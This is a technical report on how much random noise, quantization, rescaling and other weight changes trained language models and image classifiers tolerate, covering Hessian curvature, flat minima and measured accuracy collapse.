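# How much noise and modification trained neural networks tolerate before losing ability

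## What a perturbation is and how its size is measured

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts with random values for these numbers and adjusts them in many small steps until the network's outputs fit a large collection of examples. Afterwards the numbers normally stay fixed, and anyone who has them can copy the network exactly.

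A perturbation is any change to the weights after training. Engineers often make such changes, mostly to save memory or to teach a trained network something new. This report covers adding random noise, rounding the weights to fewer bits (quantization), deleting weights or whole layers (pruning), corrupting single weights, training further on a smaller dataset (fine-tuning), editing weights directly, and averaging several fine-tuned copies into one network (a model soup).

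### Layers, loss and benchmark scores

A network's weights are arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and applies a simple fixed function to each sum before passing the results to the next layer. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Hidden units are the parts inside the network that compute these sums, and the weights between two consecutive layers form a table, or matrix.

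Most of the evidence on perturbations comes from language models, which have dozens of layers and billions of weights. Given some text, a language model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and turns the scores into probabilities. The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit real text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. A loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of about 10, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

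A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and accuracy is the share that the model gets right. Loss and accuracy both measure skill, but a perturbation can affect them very differently.

### The proposal to vary the copies

Identical copies of a system share every weakness. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, raised this as a security problem for ordinary software, because a break-in script that worked on one machine worked on thousands. They proposed randomizing everything a programming language leaves arbitrary while keeping each program's specified behaviour the same. To demonstrate this, they altered a compiler to pad the larger memory requests by a random 8 to 64 bytes. The padding disrupted an attack on a Linux printing program because the attack depended on exact distances in memory.

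Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, applied the idea to neural networks. They considered a seller who supplies one image classifier to many buyers. A malicious buyer searches their own copy for an input it misclassifies, such as a doctored road sign, and then uses that input against the other copies. If the copies are identical, the attack always carries over. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the parameters of each copy in a different way, without retraining. On a dataset of traffic signs, one common attack carried over 0.5% of the time with their best method, compared with 6.5% for networks trained separately with different randomness. The method planted artificial features that drew the attacker's search to a different place in each copy, so the result is little evidence of what undirected changes,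 such as random noise, would achieve.

The same worry applies to digital minds, if there are any, because every copy would start with the same blind spots. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2021) counts fast and exact reproduction among the most basic features of software, so a few originals could quickly give rise to a very large population.

Separate training doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both erred, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The errors of slightly altered copies of a single network are presumably even more correlated.

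Suppose someone copies one trained network (the template) many times and alters each copy so that the copies do not all share the same weaknesses. Forrest and colleagues could use the rules of a programming language to determine which details were arbitrary. No one has such rules for a network's weights, apart from a few special cases described below, so we have to measure how large the alteration can be before the copies lose skill.

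### Noise scale, length and relative size

The simplest perturbation adds to each weight an independent random number drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on zero. The noise scale σ is the standard deviation of that curve. With σ = 0.003, about two thirds of the weights move by less than 0.003 in either direction.

A second measure treats the whole perturbation as a vector with one entry per weight and takes its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For Gaussian noise, each squared change averages σ², so the squared changes to d weights add up to about dσ², and the length is about σ√d. This estimate is very accurate when d is large. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that for σ = 1 the variance of the length is about one half, however many weights there are.

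For a model of 7 billion weights, √d is about 83,666, so noise with σ = 0.003 has a length of about 251. Chen and colleagues list 250.99 for Qwen2.5-7B, an openly released language model from Alibaba. The length varies by only about 0.002 between draws, so different draws move the weights in different directions but almost the same distance from the template.

Length can also measure changes that have no σ, such as fine-tuning, which moves the weights in a direction determined by the new training data. Chen and colleagues measured a distance of 25.98 between the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and the version tuned for conversation. Spread evenly over 7 billion weights, that is a change of roughly 0.0003 per weight, a tenth of the noise in the example above. However, length does not show how a change is distributed across the weights. Noise with σ = 0.03 on one weight in a hundred has the same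 length as noise with σ = 0.003 on all of them.

Interpreting either σ or the length of a perturbation requires knowing how large the original weights were. The relative size of a perturbation is its length divided by the length of the weight vector it changes. For Gaussian noise, the factor √d, where d is the number of weights, cancels, leaving σ divided by the root-mean-square weight. Noise with σ = 0.003 therefore has a relative size of 15% in a matrix whose root-mean-square weight is 0.02, but only 5% in one where it is 0.06.

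### Why raw distance misleads

Two networks can be far apart in weight space and still compute exactly the same function. For example, suppose a hidden ReLU unit receives the number 2 through a weight of 3 and sends its output through a weight of 0.5. Its weighted input is 6, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the unit passes on 3. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 changes them to 30 and 0.05. The weighted input is then 60, and the unit still passes on 3.

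*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) applies this property to whole layers. The property holds because applying ReLU to ten times a number gives ten times the original result. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 therefore changes every weight in both layers but leaves the network's output the same for every input. If the two layers' weight vectors start with equal length, this perturbation is about 6.4 times as long as their original combined weight vector.

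The rescaled network computes the same function but is more sensitive to noise. The weights in its second layer are now a tenth of their former size, so noise with a given σ is ten times larger relative to them. When the noise is small, the loss rises with the square of its size, so the same noise in that layer now does about a hundred times the damage. Dinh and colleagues concluded that most measures of how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights, such as its curvature, can come out almost arbitrarily high or low for the same function. A raw σ is therefore a poor basis for ranking unrelated networks by noise tolerance. The comparison is less suspect within one model family, whose models are made in much the same way.

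Reordering hidden units has the same effect. If two units swap places, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, the next layer receives the same total as before. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this and many related symmetries. A layer of n hidden units has n! equivalent orderings, which is more than 10^157 for 100 units. Shuffling a layer whose units have unrelated weights produces a change with a relative size of about 1.4. Random noise of that size would be larger overall than the original weights. Averaging two networks requires taking such reorderings into account.

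*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) states that the reordering symmetry holds for any fixed function, not just ReLU, while free rescaling requires a function whose output scales in proportion to its input, which excludes several older choices such as the sigmoid. Language models have additional symmetries. In attention, the component that relates the tokens of a text to one another, the model multiplies a "query" by a "key". Zhao and colleagues show that any invertible change to the query weights can be undone in the key weights. For example, doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves the model's output unchanged.

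The usual remedy is to scale the noise to each weight matrix, for example to 1% of that matrix's typical weight. Rescaling a layer by 10 then also multiplies the noise by 10, and the damage stays the same. This remedy is incomplete because each hidden unit in a ReLU network has its own free scaling factor, and using one noise level per matrix removes only the factor that all units share. It also doesn't account for reordering the units.

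Networks also have a looser kind of redundancy that does not depend on exact symmetry. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, looked for directions in which a network's weights can move while its outputs stay practically constant on a particular dataset. For example, if a ReLU unit outputs zero for some of the inputs, its incoming weights can change, within limits, without affecting how the network treats those inputs. In a small ReLU network with layers 64 units wide, the median distance the weights could move along these directions was about 300 times the distance along generic ones. The outputs stay nearly constant only on the dataset's inputs, and the altered network may well act differently on others, which is both a risk and an advantage for anyone hoping to diversify copies.

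Distance in weight space therefore needs to be reported with a measurement of behaviour. Dinh and colleagues make the same point about training, where the aim is to control how the mapping from input to output changes and the parameters are of no interest in themselves. For the same reason, the easiest way to make copies of a network differ, which is to reorder the hidden units in each one, gives little protection. The copies would keep their skill, but they would all fail on exactly the same inputs. Reordering would only hinder an attacker who tampers with stored weights at known positions.

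### A slope and a cliff

Behaviour can be measured in more than one way, and the choice affects the apparent limit. Consider a question that hinges on one token, with two serious candidates. The model picks the candidate with the higher score, and the margin is the lead of the right one over the wrong one. Let a growing perturbation eat into that lead:

| Margin | Probability of the right token | Loss | Mark |
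|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | right |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | right |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | right |
| −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.74 | wrong |

The loss climbs from the first step. The mark does not move until the margin has gone, and then it flips at once.

Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, turned this intuition into a statistic for the realistic case of many candidate tokens. Their margin-to-spread ratio is the gap between the right token's score and the average wrong score, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong scores. They proved a lower bound on the average share of wrong tokens that stay below the right one when noise disturbs the scores, and this bound rises with the ratio. With a ratio of 10 and noise as large as the spread, the average share is at least 97%. This is a weak guarantee for a language model, which chooses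 among tens of thousands of tokens and makes an error if even one wrong token scores above the right one.

A benchmark averages over many questions, so if their margins varied widely, accuracy would decline gradually as the perturbation grew. Accuracy drops sharply only when many answers fail at about the same size of perturbation. Long answers make this more likely. If every token in a 200-token program has to be right, the program comes out correct 82% of the time at 99.9% reliability per token, 13% of the time at 99%, and practically never at 95%. Real programs are more forgiving, since there is usually more than one way to write them.

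Chen and colleagues found both shapes in the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, depending on how they scored it. When they used the likelihood that the model assigned to answers, performance changed smoothly as the noise grew. When they marked its written answers right or wrong, scores hardly changed within a region around the trained weights, which they call a basin, and dropped steeply at its edge. On coding tasks, the score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at σ = 0.003 and to zero at σ = 0.006. They attribute their apparent disagreement with Peng and colleagues, who reported a gradual decline in 2024, to this difference in scoring.

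Chen and colleagues do not think that the threshold explains everything. If it did, copies inside the basin should produce the same text word for word, at least when the model always picks its top-scoring token. They asked nine noisy copies for help hacking a government database. All nine refused, as the template had, but their wording varied, and one went on to offer cybersecurity advice instead. A right-or-wrong score does not capture these differences.

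## Why most directions of change are harmless and a few are not

One perturbation of a network's weights may barely change the loss while another of the same length ruins the network, because the loss rises steeply in a few directions of weight space and hardly at all in most others. For small perturbations, basic calculus gives the size of this difference.

### Slope and curvature

Let θ be the trained weights, Δ the perturbation and L the loss. The second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss of the altered network:

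L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

The gradient g lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian H is a square table that records how each slope changes with each weight.

Training moves the weights downhill until little slope remains, so Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) neglect the gradient term in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. The rise in loss is then half the perturbation's squared length times the curvature in its direction. For random noise, the gradient term also averages to zero however steep the slope, because the noise is as likely to point uphill as downhill. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) uses this step in a related derivation.

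A network with d weights has d perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of the Hessian, whose effects on the loss simply add up. Each has its own curvature, or eigenvalue, λ. A perturbation that moves the weights by a₁ along the first eigenvector, a₂ along the second and so on raises the loss by

½ (λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + … + λ_d a_d²)

Gaussian noise moves the weights along every eigenvector by a random amount whose average square is σ². The average rise in loss is therefore σ²/2 times the sum of the eigenvalues, called the trace of the Hessian. The most harmful perturbation of length r lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and raises the loss by r²/2 times that eigenvalue.

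Noise has a squared length of about dσ², so at length r its average damage is r²/2 times the mean eigenvalue. The worst change of the same length multiplies this damage by the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the mean. If no direction has negative curvature, this ratio ranges from 1, when the loss curves equally in every direction, to d, when all the curvature is in one direction.

### A worked example

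Suppose a network has one million weights. Ten directions have a curvature of 100, and the other 999,990 have a curvature of 0.0001. The trace is about 1,000 + 100 = 1,100. Noise with σ = 0.001 has a length of 1 and raises the loss by ½ × 0.000001 × 1,100, or about 0.00055. A change of the same length along one of the steep directions raises the loss by ½ × 100 = 50, about 91,000 times as much.

Noise does so little harm because it moves the weights in all million directions at once. The part of the noise within the ten steep directions has a length of only about 0.003, yet it causes 91% of the damage. Because most of the damage comes from so few directions, it varies between draws, typically by about 0.0002 either way, even though the length of the noise hardly varies.

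The loss would not actually rise by 50, because the approximation would fail long before that point. For comparison, a language model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. By the same arithmetic, a step of only 0.0033 in a steep direction does as much damage as noise of length 1, while a step in a flat direction could be a thousand times longer for the same damage.

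### Curvature in real networks

The Hessian of a network with one million weights has a trillion entries, so for large networks researchers multiply it by chosen vectors instead of computing it in full. Each product takes about two gradient computations, one on either side of the trained weights. They use repeated products to find the largest eigenvalues and an approximate histogram, or spectrum, of the others.

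The first Hessian spectra came from tiny networks, one with just 70 hidden units. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) recounts that these measurements, made in 2016 and 2017, showed a bulk of small eigenvalues and a few large outliers, often as many as there were classes. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) confirmed the pattern in an image classifier with 28 million weights. Most eigenvalues lay close to zero, partly because the network had far more weights than its 50,000 training examples could determine.

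*Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports figures for a ten-class classifier that resemble the worked example. Eight eigenvalues were between 20.5 and 828.6, far above the bulk of the eigenvalues, which had a median of 0.0134. The largest was about 62,000 times that median. The outliers correspond to the average gradients of the classes.

Small eigenvalues can matter if there are enough of them. If a million directions each had a curvature of 0.0134, they would add 13,400 to the trace, whereas the eight outliers cannot add more than about 6,600. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) argues that the bulk's tiny eigenvalues hold a non-trivial share of the Hessian's total energy. The bulk can therefore contribute much of the damage from random noise, even though the outliers determine the worst case.

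Language models have thousands of steep directions. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained models with 150 million weights and computed 1,200 Hessian products for each spectrum, enough to resolve eigenvalues over a million times smaller than the largest. In the runs with small and medium batches, a group of large eigenvalues was separate from the rest, and it had about as many members as the vocabulary had tokens (8,192). Most of the corresponding directions lay in the layer that turns the model's internal state into a score for each token.

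The remaining eigenvalues followed a power law. The i-th largest was roughly proportional to 1/i^0.65 for the Hessian and to 1/i^0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix, a simplified Hessian with no negative eigenvalues. With an exponent near 1, the eigenvalues ranked from 100,000 to one million add about as much to the trace as those ranked from one million to ten million. With an exponent of 0.65, the second group adds more. Unlike in the worked example, much of the damage from random noise in such a model therefore comes from millions of mildly curved directions spread across all layers.

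Language models also have directions of negative curvature, in which the loss bends downwards. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters, so the model was not at a minimum on the text they used. Their estimate is rough, because it uses only ten Hessian products and short passages of Wikipedia text that may differ from the training data, but it is a reason to be careful about saying such models are at a minimum. The formula for noise still applies, but negative eigenvalues offset positive ones in the trace, so a small trace does not necessarily mean that every direction is flat.

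Granziol and Juarev also tested the common shortcut of treating each layer's curvature separately. In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, the shortcut gave products that were off by 94% on average. Changes to different layers interact, so the damage from a coordinated change such as fine-tuning generally doesn't equal the sum of the damage from changing each layer alone. Independent noise is an exception, because the interactions average out and the trace of the whole Hessian is exactly the sum of the layers' traces.

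### Flat minima and the bits a weight needs

The idea that tolerance to weight changes is desirable in itself predates modern deep learning. *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, a conference paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber that preceded their better-known 1997 article, defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays below a tolerable level. To make this computable, they looked for the largest box around the weights that fits within such a region. The wider the box is along an axis, the less precisely the corresponding weight must be specified.

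They connected this to the principle of minimum description length. Under this principle, a model that takes fewer bits to write down tends to do better on data it did not train on. If the tolerated range of a weight doubles, the weight takes one bit less to write down, so a network of a million weights that tolerates twice the error in each needs a million fewer bits. A network in a sharp minimum needs precise weights, and some of that precision may encode chance details of the training data.

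Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built a training method that searches for large boxes in weight space where the error stays low. In one test, the network learned to separate two classes from 200 noisy examples, and the best possible error rate on new data was 9.27%. Over ten runs, the network's error rate was 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum with ordinary training and 0.00 to 0.25 points above it with their method.

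Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, revived the idea to explain why training with very large batches gave worse networks, as practitioners had noticed. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard family of training methods, estimates the gradient at each step from a random batch of examples. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training data. The large-batch versions scored 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower on test data, though they mostly fitted the training data about as well.

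The large-batch networks were also far sharper. Keskar and colleagues searched a small box around each network's weights for the highest loss, and the relative rise was between 9 and 220 times greater for large batches than for small ones. But the loss around the large-batch networks rose steeply only within a small subspace, for example 5% of the whole space. A search of just 100 random directions found much smaller rises. In one fully connected network trained with large batches, the loss rose by about 205% in the full search and by 9% in the random directions.

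### PAC-Bayes bounds

The description-length argument has a more rigorous relative in learning theory. A PAC-Bayes bound limits how badly a network can do on new data, and it applies to a whole cloud of networks at once, such as all the noisy copies of one template. It involves two probability distributions over weights. The prior P is fixed before training, and Q may depend on the training data. For a loss between 0 and 1, and m independent training examples, a standard version holds for every Q with probability at least 1 − δ:

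average test loss under Q ≤ average training loss under Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q differs from P. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) starts from a bound of this kind to justify a training method that favours flat minima.

Noise tolerance affects the bound through the choice of Q. Let Q be Gaussian noise with scale σ around the trained weights, and P the same noise around the initial weights. If training moved the weights by a distance D, *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) gives the divergence as D²/(2σ²). Suppose D = 10, m = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. With σ = 0.1, the divergence is 5,000 and the square root is 0.22, so the noisy copies can do at most 22 percentage points worse on new data than on the training data. With σ = 0.01, the square root is 2.24, so the bound is useless because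 the loss cannot exceed 1.

A larger σ therefore gives a tighter guarantee, but it also raises the training loss in the first term by about σ²/2 times the trace. A flat network can tolerate a larger σ. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) stresses that flatness controls only the training-loss term, and that the distance from the prior matters too. *Rényi Sharpness* lists 1/σ² as a measure of flatness in its own right, which makes the noise a network tolerates a predictor of how well it generalizes.

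If a network tolerates noise and has not moved far from the prior, the bound guarantees that it will do about as well on new data as on its training data. A network that tolerates little noise may also do so, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

### The dispute over flatness

Researchers still dispute whether flatness causes good generalization. Dinh and colleagues' rescaling argument rules out raw curvature as the cause. In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025) accept this for the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and instead propose its "soft rank", roughly the number of directions with appreciable curvature.

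Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, raise a different objection, that some functions require a sharper minimum. When they moved the boundary between the two classes closer to the data in artificial classification tasks, sharpness could rise even when the network classified new data perfectly.

Large comparisons partly support the link between flatness and generalization. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. Two measures that combined sharpness with weight size scored only 0.360 and 0.398 for how consistently they ranked the networks, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Cheng and colleagues kept sharpness and complexity as two separate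 numbers and found that together they explained generalization well in many settings, but not all.

The best evidence that flatness matters for generalization comes from measures that correct for rescaling. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) reports experiments on grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalize only much later. Steering training away from solutions that were flat by such a measure delayed generalization considerably, which is evidence that flatness plays a causal role, at least in this setting. Overall, the results support flatness as one useful predictor among several, provided the measure suits the network.

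Researchers also disagree about whether ordinary training tends to end in flat minima. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the randomness of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima, and *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* argues that SGD favours flat minima exponentially more than sharp ones. But researchers have often seen sharpness increase during training.

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, studied a model simple enough to solve exactly, a deep linear network (a chain of matrices with no ReLU between them) that learns a linear rule from noisy examples. Infinitely many settings of its weights fit the data equally well, and some are arbitrarily sharp. In the limit of small training steps, SGD converges to the one where the gradient varies least from one example to the next, so it has no inherent bias toward flatness.

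The solution that fluctuates least is also the flattest only if the label noise is equally strong in every output direction. If the noise is uneven, SGD settles on a sharper solution, and the sharpness can grow without limit as the imbalance grows. Xu and colleagues confirmed the trend in nonlinear networks, including transformers, the design behind most language models. When they switched a linear network from random batches to the full dataset partway through training, the sharpening stopped.

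They suggest that language produces this imbalance, because words like "the" are easy to predict while nouns and verbs are not. If so, language models would tend towards sharper solutions. However, the theory covers only small training steps and does not describe how training reaches its end point. The result is compatible with the earlier findings in favour of flatness, which would hold where fluctuation and sharpness coincide.

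### Tolerance is a separate question

Tolerance is about how a network performs on the same data after its weights change, whereas generalization is about how unchanged weights perform on new data. For small perturbations, the link between curvature and tolerance follows from calculus, however either dispute turns out. Cheng and colleagues use the same expansion to measure sharpness by adding noise. As the noise shrinks, the average rise in loss divided by σ² approaches half the trace (in their version, the noise on each weight is proportional to that weight).

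The higher curvature of Dinh and colleagues' rescaled network accurately predicts its fragility but not its performance on new data. Similarly, a sharper network may perform better than a flatter one when unaltered, yet tolerate noisy copying less well. Curvature also depends on the data. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* found clear differences in magnitude between Hessians computed on training and on test examples, so a network's tolerance on one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

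### Where the approximation stops holding

The expansion ignores everything beyond the squared term, and as Watts and colleagues point out, low curvature does not guarantee that a change is harmless outside the radius where the loss is close to quadratic. Meterez and colleagues tested how long the quadratic approximation holds during training. At ten points in each run, they replaced the loss with a quadratic built from the Gauss-Newton matrix, continued training on it, and checked how long the improvement stayed within 10% of the true improvement. When they started halfway through training, the quadratic held for at most 1.9% of the total training budget. When they started at the 90% mark, it held for 8.4% to 10% of the budget, and 10% was the longest they tried.

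That is encouraging for anyone who alters finished networks, but training steps are very different from random noise. Published spectra also describe only a tiny neighbourhood around the weights. Granziol and Juarev obtained clear outliers in a 160-million-parameter model only when they compared gradients at steps of length 0.0001 to 0.001. Noise with σ = 0.003 moves the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model by a similar amount along any single direction, but the total distance is about 251. The curvature that far away may be different.

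Cheng and colleagues found that sharpness measured with larger perturbations often explained generalization much better than curvature at a point, which sometimes failed to explain it at all. The two measures can therefore rank the same networks differently, and a low trace cannot replace testing a network with noise of the intended size.

Chen and colleagues' coding scores for Qwen2.5-7B show that extrapolating from a small σ can be misleading. Under the quadratic approximation, doubling σ should quadruple the rise in loss. If the drop in score followed the same rule, it would have grown from 0.08 at σ = 0.003 to 0.32 at σ = 0.006, but the score fell to zero. All-or-nothing marking may explain the sudden drop, or the loss itself may have risen faster than the approximation predicts. In either case, the curvature at the trained weights would not have been enough to predict where the score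 would collapse.

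## Random noise added to every weight

Chen and colleagues directly measured how much random noise language models tolerate. They used the chat versions of three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and a Mistral model. For each model they drew one set of Gaussian noise and varied only its scale σ, so the weights moved away from their original values along a straight line.

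At each step the model took four benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, GSM8K of school-level word problems in mathematics, HumanEval of short programming tasks, and AdvBench of harmful requests that a safe model refuses. Every answer counted as either a success or a failure. For Qwen2.5-7B, the programming scores were:

| σ | Length of the perturbation | Coding score |
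|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 84 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 167 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 251 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 335 | 0.74 |
| 0.0045 | 376 | 0.54 |
| 0.005 | 418 | 0.45 |
| 0.0055 | 460 | 0.11 |
| 0.006 | 502 | 0 |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop from 0.88 to 0.86 is about three problems and could be chance. At σ = 0.003, the total loss was about 13 problems. Raising σ from 0.004 to 0.006 lowered the score from 0.74 to zero.

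The mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and the knowledge score at 0.76 up to σ = 0.0015, and the model refused every harmful request up to at least σ = 0.001. Chen and colleagues describe scores inside the basin as literally unchanged. That fits these three benchmarks at low noise, but the coding score was already falling slowly well before its steep drop. The other two models also had basins, though these ended at different noise levels for different abilities. Three models that take images as well as text had basins too.

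### Model size

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, had no clear basin, and its scores changed smoothly as the noise grew. The basin was clear at 7 billion weights and nearly twice as wide at 32 billion.

That width is measured in σ, the noise on each weight. If a model with 32 billion weights tolerates twice the σ of a 7-billion model, its weights can move more than four times as far in total, because the distance also grows with the square root of the number of weights. The models belong to one family, which makes the comparison more trustworthy than most, but they are small compared with today's leading systems. Chen and colleagues suggest that a proper scaling law would need to include both the amount of training data and the number of weights.

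### How many directions are safe

Chen and colleagues report that different random directions gave nearly identical curves, and they supported this with a statistical test. A curve along only one direction might be unrepresentative, since the weights of a model with billions of them can change in an unlimited number of directions.

The test estimates what share of all random directions leave the score intact. It draws many directions, counts those that do, and uses the Clopper-Pearson method to find the lowest true share compatible with that count. Suppose the test draws 51 directions and all of them leave the score intact. If the true share were 90% or less, this would happen less than once in 200 attempts, so one can be 99% confident that the share is above 90%. The calculation does not depend on the number of weights, so a modest sample is enough even for a very large model. Chen and colleagues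 used 100,000 samples.

For Qwen2.5-7B on the safety benchmark, with 99% confidence, more than 90% of directions cause no loss at σ = 0.01, and more than 65% cause none at σ = 0.02. The guaranteed value was considerably higher for a softer criterion, the average score over many draws of noise, which allows small losses.

The test covers only typical directions. When Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction, they found one that destroyed every ability at the smallest step they tried, but a random draw is extremely unlikely to land near it. A bound of 90% also allows up to one copy in ten to fall short of the template, so anyone making many noisy copies would still need to test each one.

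The noise levels in this test are hard to reconcile with the raw scores. Chen and colleagues give the width of Qwen2.5-7B's basin as σ = 0.003 in the comparison with fine-tuning, 0.01 in the test over directions, and 0.03 in an appendix that refers back to a passage that gives 0.003. They note that the basin extends on both sides of the template, but counting both sides only doubles the width. The choice of benchmark may explain part of the gap, since refusing a request is easier than writing a program, but they describe the safety score as constant only up to 0.001 in the raw data, and the coding score was zero at 0.006.

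The raw scores are the best guide to the edge of the basin because they are measurements of performance at each noise level. Based on the coding scores, the edge is at a noise level of about 0.002 if a loss of two points is acceptable, or about 0.003 if a loss of eight points is.

### Smooth loss, sudden failure

Chen and colleagues attribute the gradual decline that Peng and colleagues reported to scoring by likelihood instead of right-or-wrong marks. Their own figures for a much smaller model show how the loss behaves in more detail. They trained a language model with 127 million weights in the ordinary way and added noise to it:

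| σ | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05 |
| 0.005 | 3.07 |
| 0.01 | 3.13 |
| 0.015 | 3.29 |
| 0.02 | 3.68 |
| 0.025 | 4.62 |
| 0.03 | 6.08 |
| 0.035 | 7.41 |

The loss rises smoothly, but soon faster than the quadratic approximation predicts, which is that doubling σ quadruples the rise in loss. When σ doubles from 0.005 to 0.01, the rise does grow fourfold, from 0.02 to 0.08. But it grows about eightfold when σ doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, and almost thirteenfold from 0.015 to 0.03. At σ = 0.035 the perplexity is about 1,650, compared with 21 for the template. If larger models behave similarly, coding collapses suddenly both because the loss accelerates and because all-or-nothing marking hides the early damage.

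The basin could therefore be purely an effect of the marking. Chen and colleagues reject this because the refusals from their nine noisy copies varied in wording. They conclude that the basin preserves the meaning of the answers, not just the ranking of tokens.

Their evidence rules out only the simplest version of the objection, that the noise never changes the top-scoring token. Many choices of wording are near-ties that very little noise can flip. One copy, for example, said of hacking that "it would be illegal", where the template had "this" instead of "it". The choice between refusing and complying probably has a much wider margin, so noise could change the wording without changing the refusal, and the flat score could still result from a threshold. Chen and colleagues also found that easier benchmarks such as MMLU tend to have wider basins than harder ones such as GPQA, a set of difficult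 science questions, as one would expect if models answer easy questions with wider margins.

A more decisive experiment would measure the template's margin on every answer, use those margins to predict which answers a given σ should flip, and compare the prediction with the result. Until then, it is safest to assume that noise reduces a model's margins before it lowers any score, so a noisy copy with a perfect score may tolerate less rounding or further noise than the template did.

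### Image classifiers

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, added Gaussian noise to all the weights of five image classifiers. They tried eight values of σ between 0.0005 and 0.1 and recorded the first that lowered accuracy by at least ten percentage points on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories.

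| Model | Highest σ tried that cost under ten points | Next σ tried | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at the next σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 81.20% | 31.68% |
| RepVGG-A2 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 76.96% | 0.08% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 81.48% | 41.20% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.005 | 0.01 | 82.74% | 40.70% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 77.80% | 19.68% |

The actual losses ranged from 40 to 77 points, so the ten-point limit lies between the two noise levels in each row. Alkhatib and his co-authors used a single random seed, so the exact accuracies are less reliable than the large differences between models.

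These classifiers also fail abruptly. RepVGG-A2 fell from at least 67% accuracy to chance when σ doubled. A classifier gives one answer per image, so a sudden collapse can happen without a chain of hundreds of tokens that all have to be right.

EfficientNet-B0 tolerated a σ about 20 times as large as ResNet-50 did. The damage depends on σ relative to the typical size of the weights, which varies between architectures, so EfficientNet-B0 is not necessarily 20 times as robust.

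A common rule for setting weights before training gives them a typical size of √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs to a hidden unit. This keeps signals from growing or shrinking as they pass through the layers. Some units in ResNet-50 take input from a 3 × 3 patch in 512 channels, so n is 4,608 and the typical weight starts at about 0.021. Many units in EfficientNet-B0 take input from a 3 × 3 patch in one channel, so n is 9 and the typical weight starts at about 0.47. Noise with σ = 0.01 is 48% of the typical starting weight in the first case and 2% in the second. Training changes these values, and EfficientNet-B0 also has layers with many inputs, so the rule probably explains only part of the difference.

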